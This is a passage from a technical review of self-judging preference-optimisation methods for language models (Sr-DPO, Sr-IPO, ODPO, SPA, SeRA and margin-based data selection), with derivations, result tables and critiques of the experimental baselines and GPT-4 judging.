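This is the ordinary margin $m$ with $p$ added to all four probabilities. Sr-DPO multiplies it by a constant $\lambda$ and subtracts the result inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sr-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda\,\text{sg}[\Delta]\big)\big]$$

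The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that $\Delta$ is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the loss by shrinking $\Delta$, for example by making the rejected answer more likely after the instruction.

One training step of Sr-DPO runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Compute the four log-probabilities that DPO needs for each pair, and from them the margin $m$.
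3. Put the instruction before the question, compute four more log-probabilities, and from them $\Delta$.
4. Update the model with the DPO gradient, using the weight $\sigma(\lambda\Delta - m)$ in place of $\sigma(-m)$.

Suppose the two pairs about the boiling point of water, one with a clumsy rejected answer and the other with a false one, have both reached a margin of 1.0, where DPO gives each a weight of 0.27. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a refinement of 0.8 for the pair with the false answer gives an offset of 0.4 and raises the weight to $\sigma(0.4 - 1.0) = 0.35$. A refinement of 0.1 for the pair with the clumsy answer raises the weight only to 0.28. The pair with the false answer now changes the model about a quarter more than the other pair does.

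The refinement is negative when training has made the rejected answer gain more than the chosen one after the instruction. At a refinement of −0.8, the weight drops to 0.20, so Sr-DPO also reduces the influence of pairs where the score contradicts the label.

### Where the refinement gets its information

At the start of training, the refinement and the ordinary margin are both zero for every pair, so the first step is the same as in plain DPO.

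The refinement can therefore measure only the changes that preference training has made so far. Yu and colleagues present the refinement as a way to use knowledge the model already has, but any knowledge from before preference training is also in the reference model, so the ratio cancels it. The good-prompt and bad-prompt score of Liu and colleagues compares one model's probabilities under two prompts, so it can detect a difference before any preference training.

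The labels contain no gap sizes either. A large refinement for a pair can mean that many other pairs pushed the model in the same direction, or that the pair was easy to learn. Both may well occur with a wide quality gap, but neither requires one.

### When the instruction makes no difference

Suppose that the instruction has no effect on how far training has moved the two answers apart. Then $\Delta = m$, and the gradient for one pair is

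$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-(1-\lambda)m\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $(1-\lambda)\beta$ has the same gradient as Sr-DPO, except that the factor in front is $(1-\lambda)\beta$ instead of $\beta$. The two methods step in the same direction, and their step sizes differ by a constant factor. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Sr-DPO is then DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ and twice the learning rate.

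Yu and colleagues considered using the plain margin as the offset, showed that this only rescales $\beta$, and added the instruction to avoid that problem. Everything new in Sr-DPO therefore depends on the instruction making a difference.

Ma, Tian and colleagues found in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement* that a fixed instruction can improve a model's output with no first draft or feedback on a particular answer. But changing the output is not enough here, because $\Delta$ subtracts the instruction's effect on the reference model. If the instruction shifts both models' probabilities equally, it cancels out and $\Delta$ equals $m$ again. In addition, Pythia 2.8B, the smaller of the two models in the Sr-DPO experiments, had little training in following instructions.

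The available evidence does not show how much the instruction contributes. Yu and colleagues found that the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward about as often with the instruction as without it. They take this as support for their assumption that the instruction leaves preferences unchanged, but the result is just as compatible with an instruction that changes almost nothing. Comparing $\Delta$ and $m$ pair by pair would distinguish the two possibilities, since $\Delta$ and $m$ can have the same sign but very different sizes.

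### A missing baseline with a tuned β

Yu and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method and chose $\lambda$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 using the first 50 pairs of a test set. If the instruction has no effect, the first three values of $\lambda$ are equivalent to DPO with $\beta$ at 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. The researchers could therefore choose the best of several effective values of $\beta$ for Sr-DPO, but they ran DPO with only one.

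The fourth value, $\lambda = 1$, would be an extreme case, because with $\Delta = m$ each pair's weight stays at its initial value of 0.5 however large the margin becomes. The win rate rose with $\lambda$ at first and then fell, and it was lowest at $\lambda = 0$, which is plain DPO. A useful refinement would produce this curve, but so would a $\beta$ that was somewhat too high to begin with.

The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal in practice. *LSC-DPO* (2026) explains that DPO's behaviour depends on the product of $\beta$ and the log-ratio difference. The gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, and *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that these two effects can work against each other. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a fixed learning rate and an optimiser that does not adapt its step size. The model's KL divergence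 from the reference model was 0.54 per token at $\beta = 0.01$ and peaked at 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$. At still smaller values of $\beta$, the gradients were so weak that the model hardly changed.

Under the neutral-instruction assumption, $\lambda$ lowers the scale inside the sigmoid to $(1-\lambda)\beta$ but leaves the factor in front at $\beta$. A fair baseline would therefore tune the learning rate together with $\beta$. This matters less with RMSprop, the optimiser in the Sr-DPO experiments, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which removes most of a constant factor.

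Two further controls would be easy to run. One would give every pair the same offset, and the other would assign the computed refinements to pairs at random. If Sr-DPO beat DPO with a tuned $\beta$ but did no better than the random version, the gain would come from having an offset at all, not from matching each offset to its pair.

### What the proofs establish

The theoretical case for the refinement rests on two assumptions:

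1. The model's implicit reward is higher for the better answer in every pair.
2. Adding the instruction to the question does not change which of the two answers is better.

The first assumption is false at the start of training, and the accuracy tests by Razin and colleagues suggest that it remains false for many pairs afterwards.

From these assumptions, Yu and colleagues derive a two-part proposition that uses the refinement function to measure each answer's distance from the best possible answer, $y^*$. The first part is an algebraic identity in which the refinement for a pair equals the rejected answer's distance from $y^*$ minus the chosen answer's distance, because the terms for $y^*$ cancel. The second part is that the better answer always has the smaller distance. Together, they imply that $\Delta$ is positive whenever the chosen answer is better. This conclusion is close to the assumptions,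 which already require the implicit reward to put the two answers in the right order after the instruction.

The method uses the size of $\Delta$ as a proxy for the size of the quality gap, so ordering the answers correctly is not enough. A corollary shows that, for two pairs with the same prompt, if the first has both the better chosen answer and the worse rejected answer, then it has a wider true gap and a larger refinement. This follows from the ordering alone, because the first pair's gap contains the second's.

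In all other cases the corollary is silent, and the refinement can get the gaps the wrong way round while satisfying both assumptions. Here are four answers to one prompt, with invented scores:

| Answer | True quality | Implicit reward after the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.0 |
| B | 9 | 0.2 |
| C | 8 | 0.1 |
| D | 2 | 0.0 |

The implicit reward ranks all four correctly. The pair of B and D has a true gap of 7 and a refinement of 0.2, while the pair of A and C has a true gap of 2 and a refinement of 2.9. Sr-DPO would therefore give the larger offset to the pair with the smaller gap. The corollary does not rule this out, because although D is worse than C, B is also worse than A. The corollary also does not apply to a dataset with only one pair per prompt, since there are no pairs to compare. Whether pairs with larger gaps get larger refinements therefore has to be tested empirically.

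### Sr-IPO and a missing factor

Sr-IPO moves IPO's target for the log-ratio difference, here called $D$, separately for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sr-IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D - \lambda\,\text{sg}[\Delta] - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Sr-IPO uses the same training procedure as Sr-DPO apart from the loss. In principle it uses the quality gap more neatly, because pairs with a larger refinement get a higher target.

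In practice the adjustment in Sr-IPO is small, because the refinement contains the factor $\beta$ and $D$ does not, so they are on different scales. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.8$, the target moves only from 5 to 5.4. The effect is far more noticeable in Sr-DPO, where the same numbers give an offset of 0.4 against a margin of 1.0.

The mismatch seems to come from a slip in the derivation. Yu and colleagues start from the IPO objective and add $\lambda$ times the implicit reward after the instruction. The whole reward should then be divided by $\beta$, as in the derivation of DPO, but in the printed proof they divide only IPO's preference term. With both terms divided, the target would be $1/(2\beta) + \lambda\Delta/\beta$, or 9 in the example. Because $\beta$ is constant, the slip has the same effect as using a $\lambda$ ten times smaller, so the experiments tested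 Sr-IPO only with weak refinements. If the instruction makes no difference, Sr-IPO at $\lambda = 0.5$ is IPO with its target raised from 5 to about 5.3.

### Results on conversation benchmarks

In their first experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then applied each of the four methods to the same data. GPT-4 compared the resulting models on MT-Bench and on Vicuna-Bench, a set of single-turn questions covering similar subjects.

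| Comparison | MT-Bench: win / tie / loss (%) | Vicuna-Bench: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sr-DPO against DPO | 45.62 / 33.76 / 20.62 | 63.75 / 13.75 / 22.50 |
| Sr-IPO against IPO | 38.75 / 25.00 / 26.25 | 60.00 / 8.75 / 31.25 |
| Sr-DPO against IPO | 42.50 / 21.25 / 36.25 | 66.25 / 11.50 / 26.25 |
| Sr-IPO against DPO | 38.61 / 28.89 / 32.50 | 61.25 / 5.00 / 33.75 |

The self-refined method wins more often than it loses in all eight comparisons. On Vicuna-Bench's 80 questions, Sr-DPO's lead over DPO corresponds to 51 wins and 18 losses, too large a difference to attribute to the choice of questions. The self-refined method's lead over IPO on MT-Bench is much less certain, at roughly 68 wins to 58 losses.

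Two entries contain errors. The percentages for Sr-IPO against IPO on MT-Bench add up to 90, and if the missing ten points are losses, Sr-IPO's lead shrinks from 12.5 points to 2.5. The percentages for Sr-DPO against IPO on Vicuna-Bench add up to 104, but this hardly matters because Sr-DPO is far ahead either way.

The four sample verdicts in the appendix raise doubts about the judging. In each, the self-refined model's answer is labelled "Assistant A" and wins. If that model's answer came first throughout the evaluation, any preference of GPT-4 for the first answer would have inflated the win rates. Three of the four winning answers are also the longer ones, and the reported win rates are not corrected for length.

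Some of GPT-4's verdicts are poor. One question asked for an apology email with an assurance that a delayed order had been sorted out. GPT-4 preferred the Sr-DPO email, which it praised for mentioning a review with fulfilment partners that does not appear in the printed text. The DPO email did state that the problem was solved. Another question asked how many lightning strikes occur on Earth each day. The IPO and Sr-IPO answers both gave 2,500, although the real number is in the millions, and GPT-4 chose the Sr-IPO answer because it said more about dangerous lightning. Four examples cannot show how common such verdicts are, but they suggest that the comparison partly rewards extra detail.

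### Results on knowledge and reasoning tests

In the second set of experiments, Yu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with each method. They tested the resulting models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science questions (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), common sense (WinoGrande and HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

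| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | Sr-DPO | IPO | Sr-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.05 | 65.27 | 61.86 | 62.46 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 59.30 | 60.30 | 46.03 | 47.87 |
| WinoGrande | 74.19 | 78.53 | 80.82 | 79.24 | 79.32 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 31.01 | 33.36 | 35.91 | 39.80 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.89 | 85.52 | 82.80 | 83.15 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 61.44 | 61.63 | 61.55 | 61.80 |
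| Average | 58.14 | 63.04 | 64.48 | 61.23 | 62.40 |

Sr-DPO improves on DPO in every test, by 1.44 points on average, compared with the 4.9 points that DPO itself adds to the starting model. The tests have fixed correct answers, so the scores don't depend on GPT-4's judgements, but they measure something rather different from preference. Yu and colleagues give one score per method with no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with another random seed. Sr-IPO's gain of 3.9 points on GSM8K is the largest in the table, which is odd because the method barely changes IPO's target.

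IPO raised the TruthfulQA score by only 2.3 points, while DPO raised it by 15.6. A target of 5 may have been too low for IPO to change this model much, which would make IPO a weak baseline. This possibility is another reason to tune $\beta$ for each method.

As the number of training pairs grew, Sr-DPO and Sr-IPO improved on ARC, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MMLU. DPO and IPO got worse on four of the six benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

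### Does the margin track the quality gap better?

The most direct test of the method's purpose used 200 random UltraFeedback pairs, each with GPT-4 scores for both answers. Yu and colleagues correlated the difference in GPT-4's scores with the trained model's log-ratio difference. The correlation rose from 0.21 with DPO to 0.26 with Sr-DPO, and from 0.11 with IPO to 0.13 with Sr-IPO. Two rank-based correlation measures gave lower values in the same order.

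With 200 pairs, a correlation of 0.26 could plausibly be anything from 0.13 to 0.38, so the improvement of 0.05 may be chance. Even if the correlation is 0.26, the margin accounts for only about 7% of the variation in GPT-4's score differences. The test also uses the ordinary margin at the end of training. There is no figure for the correlation between $\Delta$ and the score differences during training, which would show whether the refinement contains information about gap sizes.

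### The smaller margins

During training on HH-RLHF, the average log-ratio difference was smaller with Sr-DPO than with DPO, and smaller with Sr-IPO than with IPO, at similar accuracy. Yu and colleagues consider this a benefit because the methods don't always widen the distance between the two answers. But the offset should have the opposite effect, since they subtract $\Delta$ so that a large value makes the optimiser enlarge this distance.

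The neutral-instruction case shows roughly how large the effect should be. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight in DPO falls to 0.05 when the log-ratio difference reaches 30, whereas in Sr-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ it falls to that level only at 60. The prediction is more direct for Sr-IPO, because a positive refinement raises the target itself. When Amini and colleagues gave more influence to their offset, which is based on an outside score, the model earned higher rewards and moved further from its starting point, as expected.

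Negative refinements would reduce the margins, but they cannot easily explain the result, because most pairs had a positive offset. Yu and colleagues report accuracy with the instruction as the share of pairs with a positive $\Delta$, and they describe it as similar to the high accuracy without the instruction. Subtracting the offset before plotting would make the margins look smaller, but the paper's definition includes no such step. The smaller margins remain unexplained. They are also evidence against the simplest sceptical reading, that Sr-DPO is just DPO with a lower $\beta$, because a lower $\beta$ should also produce larger margins.

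### Cost and independent evidence

Sr-DPO and Sr-IPO each took 20.8 GPU hours on HH-RLHF, 24% more than the 16.8 hours each for DPO and IPO. The additional forward passes with the instruction take up the extra time. The reference model's outputs for these passes never change, so a developer could compute them once and store them.

Yu and colleagues did not include an RLHF baseline, so their results cannot show whether the refinement closes any gap between DPO and RLHF. They trained only on fixed datasets and list the lack of a version with on-policy answers as a limitation. They posted the preprint on 31 May 2024, and no peer-reviewed version, published review or independent replication appears to have followed.

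### Taking the gap from an outside score

DPO with an offset (ODPO), the method of Amini and colleagues, has the same form of loss, $-\log\sigma(m - \Delta_r)$, but computes the offset from scores $s$ that come from outside the model:

$$\Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$, and $f$ is an increasing function, usually the logarithm. Unlike the refinement function, this offset already gives pairs different weights at the first step. If $\alpha = 1$, $f$ is the logarithm and the scores differ by $d$, the pair's initial weight is $d/(1+d)$. On a seven-point human rating scale, a pair with a 1-point difference starts at 0.5, as in DPO, and a pair with a 6-point difference starts at 0.86.

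In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score the reviews from 0 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, which gives the pair an initial weight of 0.33 or less. A positive and a negative review differed by at least 1, which gives a weight of 0.5 or more. Much of the offset's effect in this task was therefore to reduce the influence of pairs with similar scores.

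The team varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for both ODPO and DPO, and plotted each resulting model's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. They then counted how many of the models that no other model beat on both measures came from each method. ODPO produced all of them with 5,000 and with 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% with 7,500. Because DPO had the same choice of $\beta$, one poor setting cannot explain its lower scores. The Sr-DPO experiments lack this control. However, ODPO had another advantage, because the classifier that set its offsets also measured the final reward.

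A second experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic, again with several values of $\beta$ for each method. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO made almost no difference to toxicity, while ODPO cut it nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO largely caught up, and ODPO's share of the best trade-offs fell to 57%. An offset seems to help most when there are few pairs, perhaps because it supplies information that the model would otherwise have to learn from many examples.

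The evidence is weaker on summarisation, the task most like ordinary use. Amini and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on summaries with human ratings and fixed $\beta$ at 0.5. At five levels of sampling randomness, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summary to DPO's on 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of 100 test prompts, and only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

ODPO needs a score for every answer, which many preference datasets lack. Sr-DPO is designed to work without these scores. UltraFeedback does have them, so the Mistral experiments could have included ODPO on the same pairs. This comparison would show how much of the benefit of a good outside score remains when the offset comes from the model itself.

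### Other sources for the offset

Several later methods keep the loss and change the source of the offset. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a common formula for ODPO and for SimPO, an earlier method that subtracts the same constant for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a separate reward model, which brings back one of the networks DPO was meant to remove. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the offset is larger for pairs to which the reference model gives low probability, so it reflects how unusual the answers are more than how far apart they are in quality.

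*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the closest relative of Sr-DPO, does not use the instruction. Its stop-gradient offset is the plain margin, which Yu and colleagues had set aside as useless. Here the offset does not reduce to a change of $\beta$, because the main term of the loss is the model's own log-probability per token, with no reference model, and the offset is not a multiple of that term. Wu and colleagues also rescale the offsets by their mean and standard deviation over the dataset, which keeps a few extreme pairs from dominating. They report better results than DPO and SimPO with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a length-controlled win rate of up to 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2. This suggests that a model's own margin can be a useful offset without any special prompt, but because the loss is different, it does not show that Sr-DPO's instruction is superfluous.

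*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses training data that include judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. Its loss requires the stronger preference to have at least as large a margin as the weaker one. These labels directly give the order of the gaps, including in the cases that the corollary for Sr-DPO leaves open, but someone has to supply them.

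## Filtering pairs and correcting their labels

An offset changes how strongly a preference pair affects training but leaves its label unchanged, so if the label is wrong, training still moves the model towards the worse answer. A developer who doubts a label can drop the pair, soften the label or flip it. Self-judging methods use the model's own score to identify doubtful labels.

### Dropping, softening and flipping

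Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the model's confidence in a label, meaning the probability that the chosen answer is better according to the implicit reward. DPO trains as if every label were certain. Label smoothing, a standard technique for noisy data, treats the label as wrong with probability $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

The slope of this loss gives the push on the margin, which is $1-\alpha-p$. With $\alpha = 0$ it is DPO's usual weight, $1-p$.

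A pair with a margin of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.55. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the push from 0.45 to 0.35. The push reaches zero at a confidence of 0.9 and reverses above it, so the margin settles at about 2.2 instead of growing without limit.

| Treatment | Push at confidence 0.55 | Push at confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Soften it ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 0.35 | −0.05 |
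| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Flip the label ($\alpha = 1$) | −0.55 | −0.95 |

The best treatment depends on how often the doubted labels are right. If 90% are right, the model should be 90% confident in them after training, which $\alpha = 0.1$ achieves. If only half are right, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and the developer may as well drop the pairs. Flipping helps only if more than half are wrong, so it requires a much better error detector than softening does.

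### How SPA labels and corrects its pairs

Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, uses softening. It starts with a small set of labelled pairs and has the model create and label the rest:

1. Train a fine-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, which is 3.3% of UltraFeedback.
2. Take new prompts without labels and have the current model write two answers to each. There are 8,000 prompts in the first round, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third.
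3. Mark the answer with the higher implicit reward as chosen, using the fine-tuned model from before step 1 as the reference model.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO. During training, flag the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence and smooth their labels with $\alpha = 0.1$.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Kim and colleagues describe the 2,000 seed labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. SPA therefore spreads a sample of GPT-4's preferences to the new pairs.

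The confidence in step 4 differs from the margin in step 3. SPA uses the previous round's model as the reference for training, so every pair starts the round with a confidence of 0.5, and flagging pairs then would be arbitrary. SPA therefore flags nothing until 20% of the training steps have passed. Each pair occurs only once per round, so its confidence when the model reaches it reflects what the model has learned from other pairs. A low confidence means the label conflicts with what the model learned from them.

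SPA's threshold is relative, so it flags the 10% of the latest 50 pairs with the lowest confidence, whether 2% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

The correction is also mild. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs with the lowest confidence, and this remains true after smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the push on flagged pairs. A flagged pair at confidence 0.40 still has a push of 0.50 after smoothing, more than the 0.40 of an unflagged pair at confidence 0.60. If the average push is about 0.45, subtracting 0.1 from the push on a tenth of the pairs reduces the total by only about 2%.

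### Noise detection with an extrapolated model

The model that doubts a label in SPA is a direct descendant of the model that assigned it, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. To make the check more independent, Kim and colleagues compute the confidence with an imaginary model that has trained further in the same direction. They work with logits, the raw scores that a network converts into token probabilities:

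$$\tilde h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

If training has raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.4, extrapolating with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds half of that increase again, giving 2.6. The extrapolated logits approximate those of a model trained with a weaker KL penalty. SPA uses a $\lambda$ of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The extrapolation needs no extra forward passes, because DPO already computes both sets of logits.

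Working out the margin of the extrapolated model shows how much the check can differ from the ordinary one:

$$\tilde m = (1+\lambda)\,m - \beta\Big[\sum_t \log Z_t(y_w) - \sum_t \log Z_t(y_l)\Big]$$

The term $(1+\lambda)m$ ranks the pairs as $m$ does, so on its own it would flag the same 10%. Any difference comes from the constants $Z_t$, which make the extrapolated probabilities add up to one at each position. These constants are largest where training has changed the model's predictions most. The extrapolated check therefore penalises a chosen answer more if it passes through many such positions, but it uses no information from outside the two models.

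### SPA's results and what the label correction adds

Kim and colleagues compared SPA with two versions of the same procedure that used other judges. One used the fine-tuned Mistral model, trained on the seed pairs to pick the better of two answers when prompted. The other used PairRM, a separate reward model trained on about 500,000 preference pairs. Both win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
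|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 7.58 | 4.72 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| DPO on all UltraFeedback labels | 11.75 | 10.03 | 6.87 |
| New pairs, prompted judge | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| New pairs, PairRM | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| New pairs, implicit reward | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| The same with smoothing | 14.70 | 19.94 | 7.09 |
| Full SPA, with extrapolation | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

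SPA roughly doubled the starting model's length-controlled win rate and beat DPO trained on the full set of labels. Most of the gain came from the new pairs, which raised the win rate from 9.03% to 14.41%. Label correction added another 0.98 points, 0.29 of which came from smoothing without extrapolation.

A gain of one point is hard to distinguish from chance. When Kim and colleagues drew three different sets of seed pairs, the length-controlled win rate after two rounds was 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%. The win rate without length control varied by only 0.3 points, so the 1.2 points that the correction added there seem less likely to be due to chance, but that measure favours long answers. On MT-Bench, the extrapolation lowered the score from 7.09 to 6.94.

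The comparison with PairRM also needs care, because full SPA used label correction. In a more controlled test, Kim and colleagues trained the same model for one more round with different judges and no label correction. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.57% to 15.08% with the implicit reward, 13.57% with PairRM and 12.83% with the plain log-probability. They attribute the implicit reward's lead to the fact that it is updated every round, whereas PairRM is fixed and the model's answers drift away from PairRM's training data. PairRM scored slightly higher than full SPA on MT-Bench. The prompted judge was a 7-billion-parameter model with little training in judging, so its low score does not show that prompted judges perform poorly in general.

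SPA made answers longer, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the uncorrected win rate rose from 25.39% after DPO on the seed pairs to 34.84% after SPA, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 24.17% to 25.03%. The label correction also does not make up for having few seed labels. With Mistral, two rounds of SPA reached 10.36% when the seed was 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels and 18.52% when it was 10%.

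### The case for wide gaps

SPA assumes that a label is probably wrong if the model has little confidence in it. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to choose which pairs to keep in an existing dataset. It first trains the model on all the given pairs. In the second and third rounds, it keeps the 70% with the widest implicit-reward margins and fills the remaining 30% with pairs that the model creates itself.

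One argument for using margins to find bad pairs is that neural networks learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. If so, a pair whose margin stays small or negative after training is likely to be an exception, such as a pair with the wrong label or one that people judged on an irrelevant feature.

To measure the effect of selection alone, Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, without any self-made pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3 compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's. Selection had win rates of 65.4% on HH-RLHF and 61.0% on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. The rates were 63.0% and 59.6% for DPO repeated over several rounds, and 64.6% and 59.5% for fresh labels from a Mistral-based reward model. Selection alone also beat training on all pairs in further tests with models from 410 million to about 7 billion parameters.

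The advantage of the full SeRA method shrinks with stronger models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, SeRA's TinyLlama beat the starting model 74.2% of the time, against 64.5% for repeated DPO. With Mistral 7B, SeRA scored 86.9% and repeated DPO 89.0%. SeRA beat repeated DPO on Mistral only when the team added far more self-made pairs, so that result is weak evidence about the value of selection.

### The case for narrow gaps

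A model may learn nothing more from a pair with a wide margin. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, therefore keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They compute the margins with a public Llama 3 model already trained on preferences, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. SDPO, an earlier selection method, favours pairs with wide margins and fairly low reward-model uncertainty.

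| Dataset | Smallest-margin tenth | Random tenth | SDPO's tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 17.46 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 16.69 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.09 | 18.74 |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four datasets, and roughly matched or beat training on the full data. SDPO's selection was never better than random selection.

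Qi and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that the DPO gradient is larger for pairs with smaller margins. Those are the margins of the model being trained, which are all zero at the start of training. The margins in the experiment come from another model, so the argument works only if the same pairs are difficult for both models. Scores from three different model families produced similarly good selections, which gives this assumption some support.

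The term "small gap" is also misleading because Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, which puts negative margins first. In those pairs, the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score. If the model's scores match 90% of the labels or fewer, the selected tenth consists entirely of such pairs. In tests by Razin and colleagues, implicit rewards matched only 65% of UltraFeedback's labels.

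Disputed pairs can be valuable if their labels are right, because they show where even an aligned model goes wrong. But training on only the most strongly disputed pairs seems to do harm. Reward models trained on the most disputed 5% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, scored 63% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71% for the most disputed 10% and 69% for a random 10%. The most disputed 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole reason. Many of their labels may be wrong.

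### Choosing which pairs to annotate

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* examines which unlabelled pairs a developer should pay annotators to label. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts from a Llama 3 8B model and computed the implicit-reward margins between them. They then chose pairs by margin and had PairRM label them in place of human annotators.

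Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best models, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same when choosing among the 28 possible pairs for one prompt and when choosing among prompts. In one comparison, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to a training set of 15,000 lowered the win rate. Over three rounds, pairs with small margins kept improving the model, while random pairs improved it little.

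Yang and colleagues also varied how they divided a fixed number of labels across rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate was 13.5% when half of the labels came in the first round and a sixth in the last, 13.1% when they were spread evenly, and 12.1% when a sixth came in the first round and half in the last.

### Neither too narrow nor too wide

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, measured the gap with an outside reward model instead of the implicit reward. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, one near the mean score $\mu$, and four at one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below the mean. They then trained four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings.

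For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing an answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%. The usual method, pairing the best answer with the worst, scored about 3 points lower. A narrow pair, $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu+\sigma$, gave 34.63%. The widest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

Besides having a small gap, the narrow pair rejects a good answer. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an answer at $\mu+\sigma$ scores higher than about 84% of the model's answers, and training on this pair makes the model less likely to produce it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the small gap or the rejection of a good answer made the model worse.

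### Six pairs under five rules

The following pairs are invented. The margin comes from the model's implicit reward and the outside gap from a reward model, in standard deviations. A negative outside gap means that the reward model disputes the label. With only six pairs, the rules need adjusted shares:

- SPA softens the pair with the lowest margin (applied here to given labels, although SPA normally makes its own).
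- SeRA keeps the four pairs with the highest margins.
- The small-gap rule of Qi and colleagues keeps the pair with the lowest margin.
- The annotation rule of Yang and colleagues sends the two pairs with margins closest to zero to an annotator.
- The sweet-spot rule of Xiao and colleagues keeps pairs with an outside gap between 3.5 and 4.5.

| Pair | Margin | Outside gap | SPA | SeRA | Small gap | Annotation | Sweet spot |
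|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right label, rejected answer is gibberish | 1.8 | 5.4 | Keep | Keep | Drop | No | Drop |
| B: right label, rejected answer has a clear error | 1.1 | 4.0 | Keep | Keep | Drop | No | Keep |
| C: wrong label, based on a misconception the model shares | 0.9 | −3.0 | Keep | Keep | Drop | No | Drop |
| D: right label, nearly a tie | 0.3 | 0.8 | Keep | Keep | Drop | Yes | Drop |
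| E: right label, based on a fact the model does not know | −0.1 | 3.6 | Keep | Drop | Drop | Yes | Keep |
| F: wrong label, a slip by the annotator | −0.9 | −2.5 | Soften | Drop | Keep | No | Drop |

The small-gap rule keeps only F, which is also the only pair that SPA softens. In a dataset without such mistakes, the rule would keep E, the pair from which this model could learn the most.

### What explains the conflict

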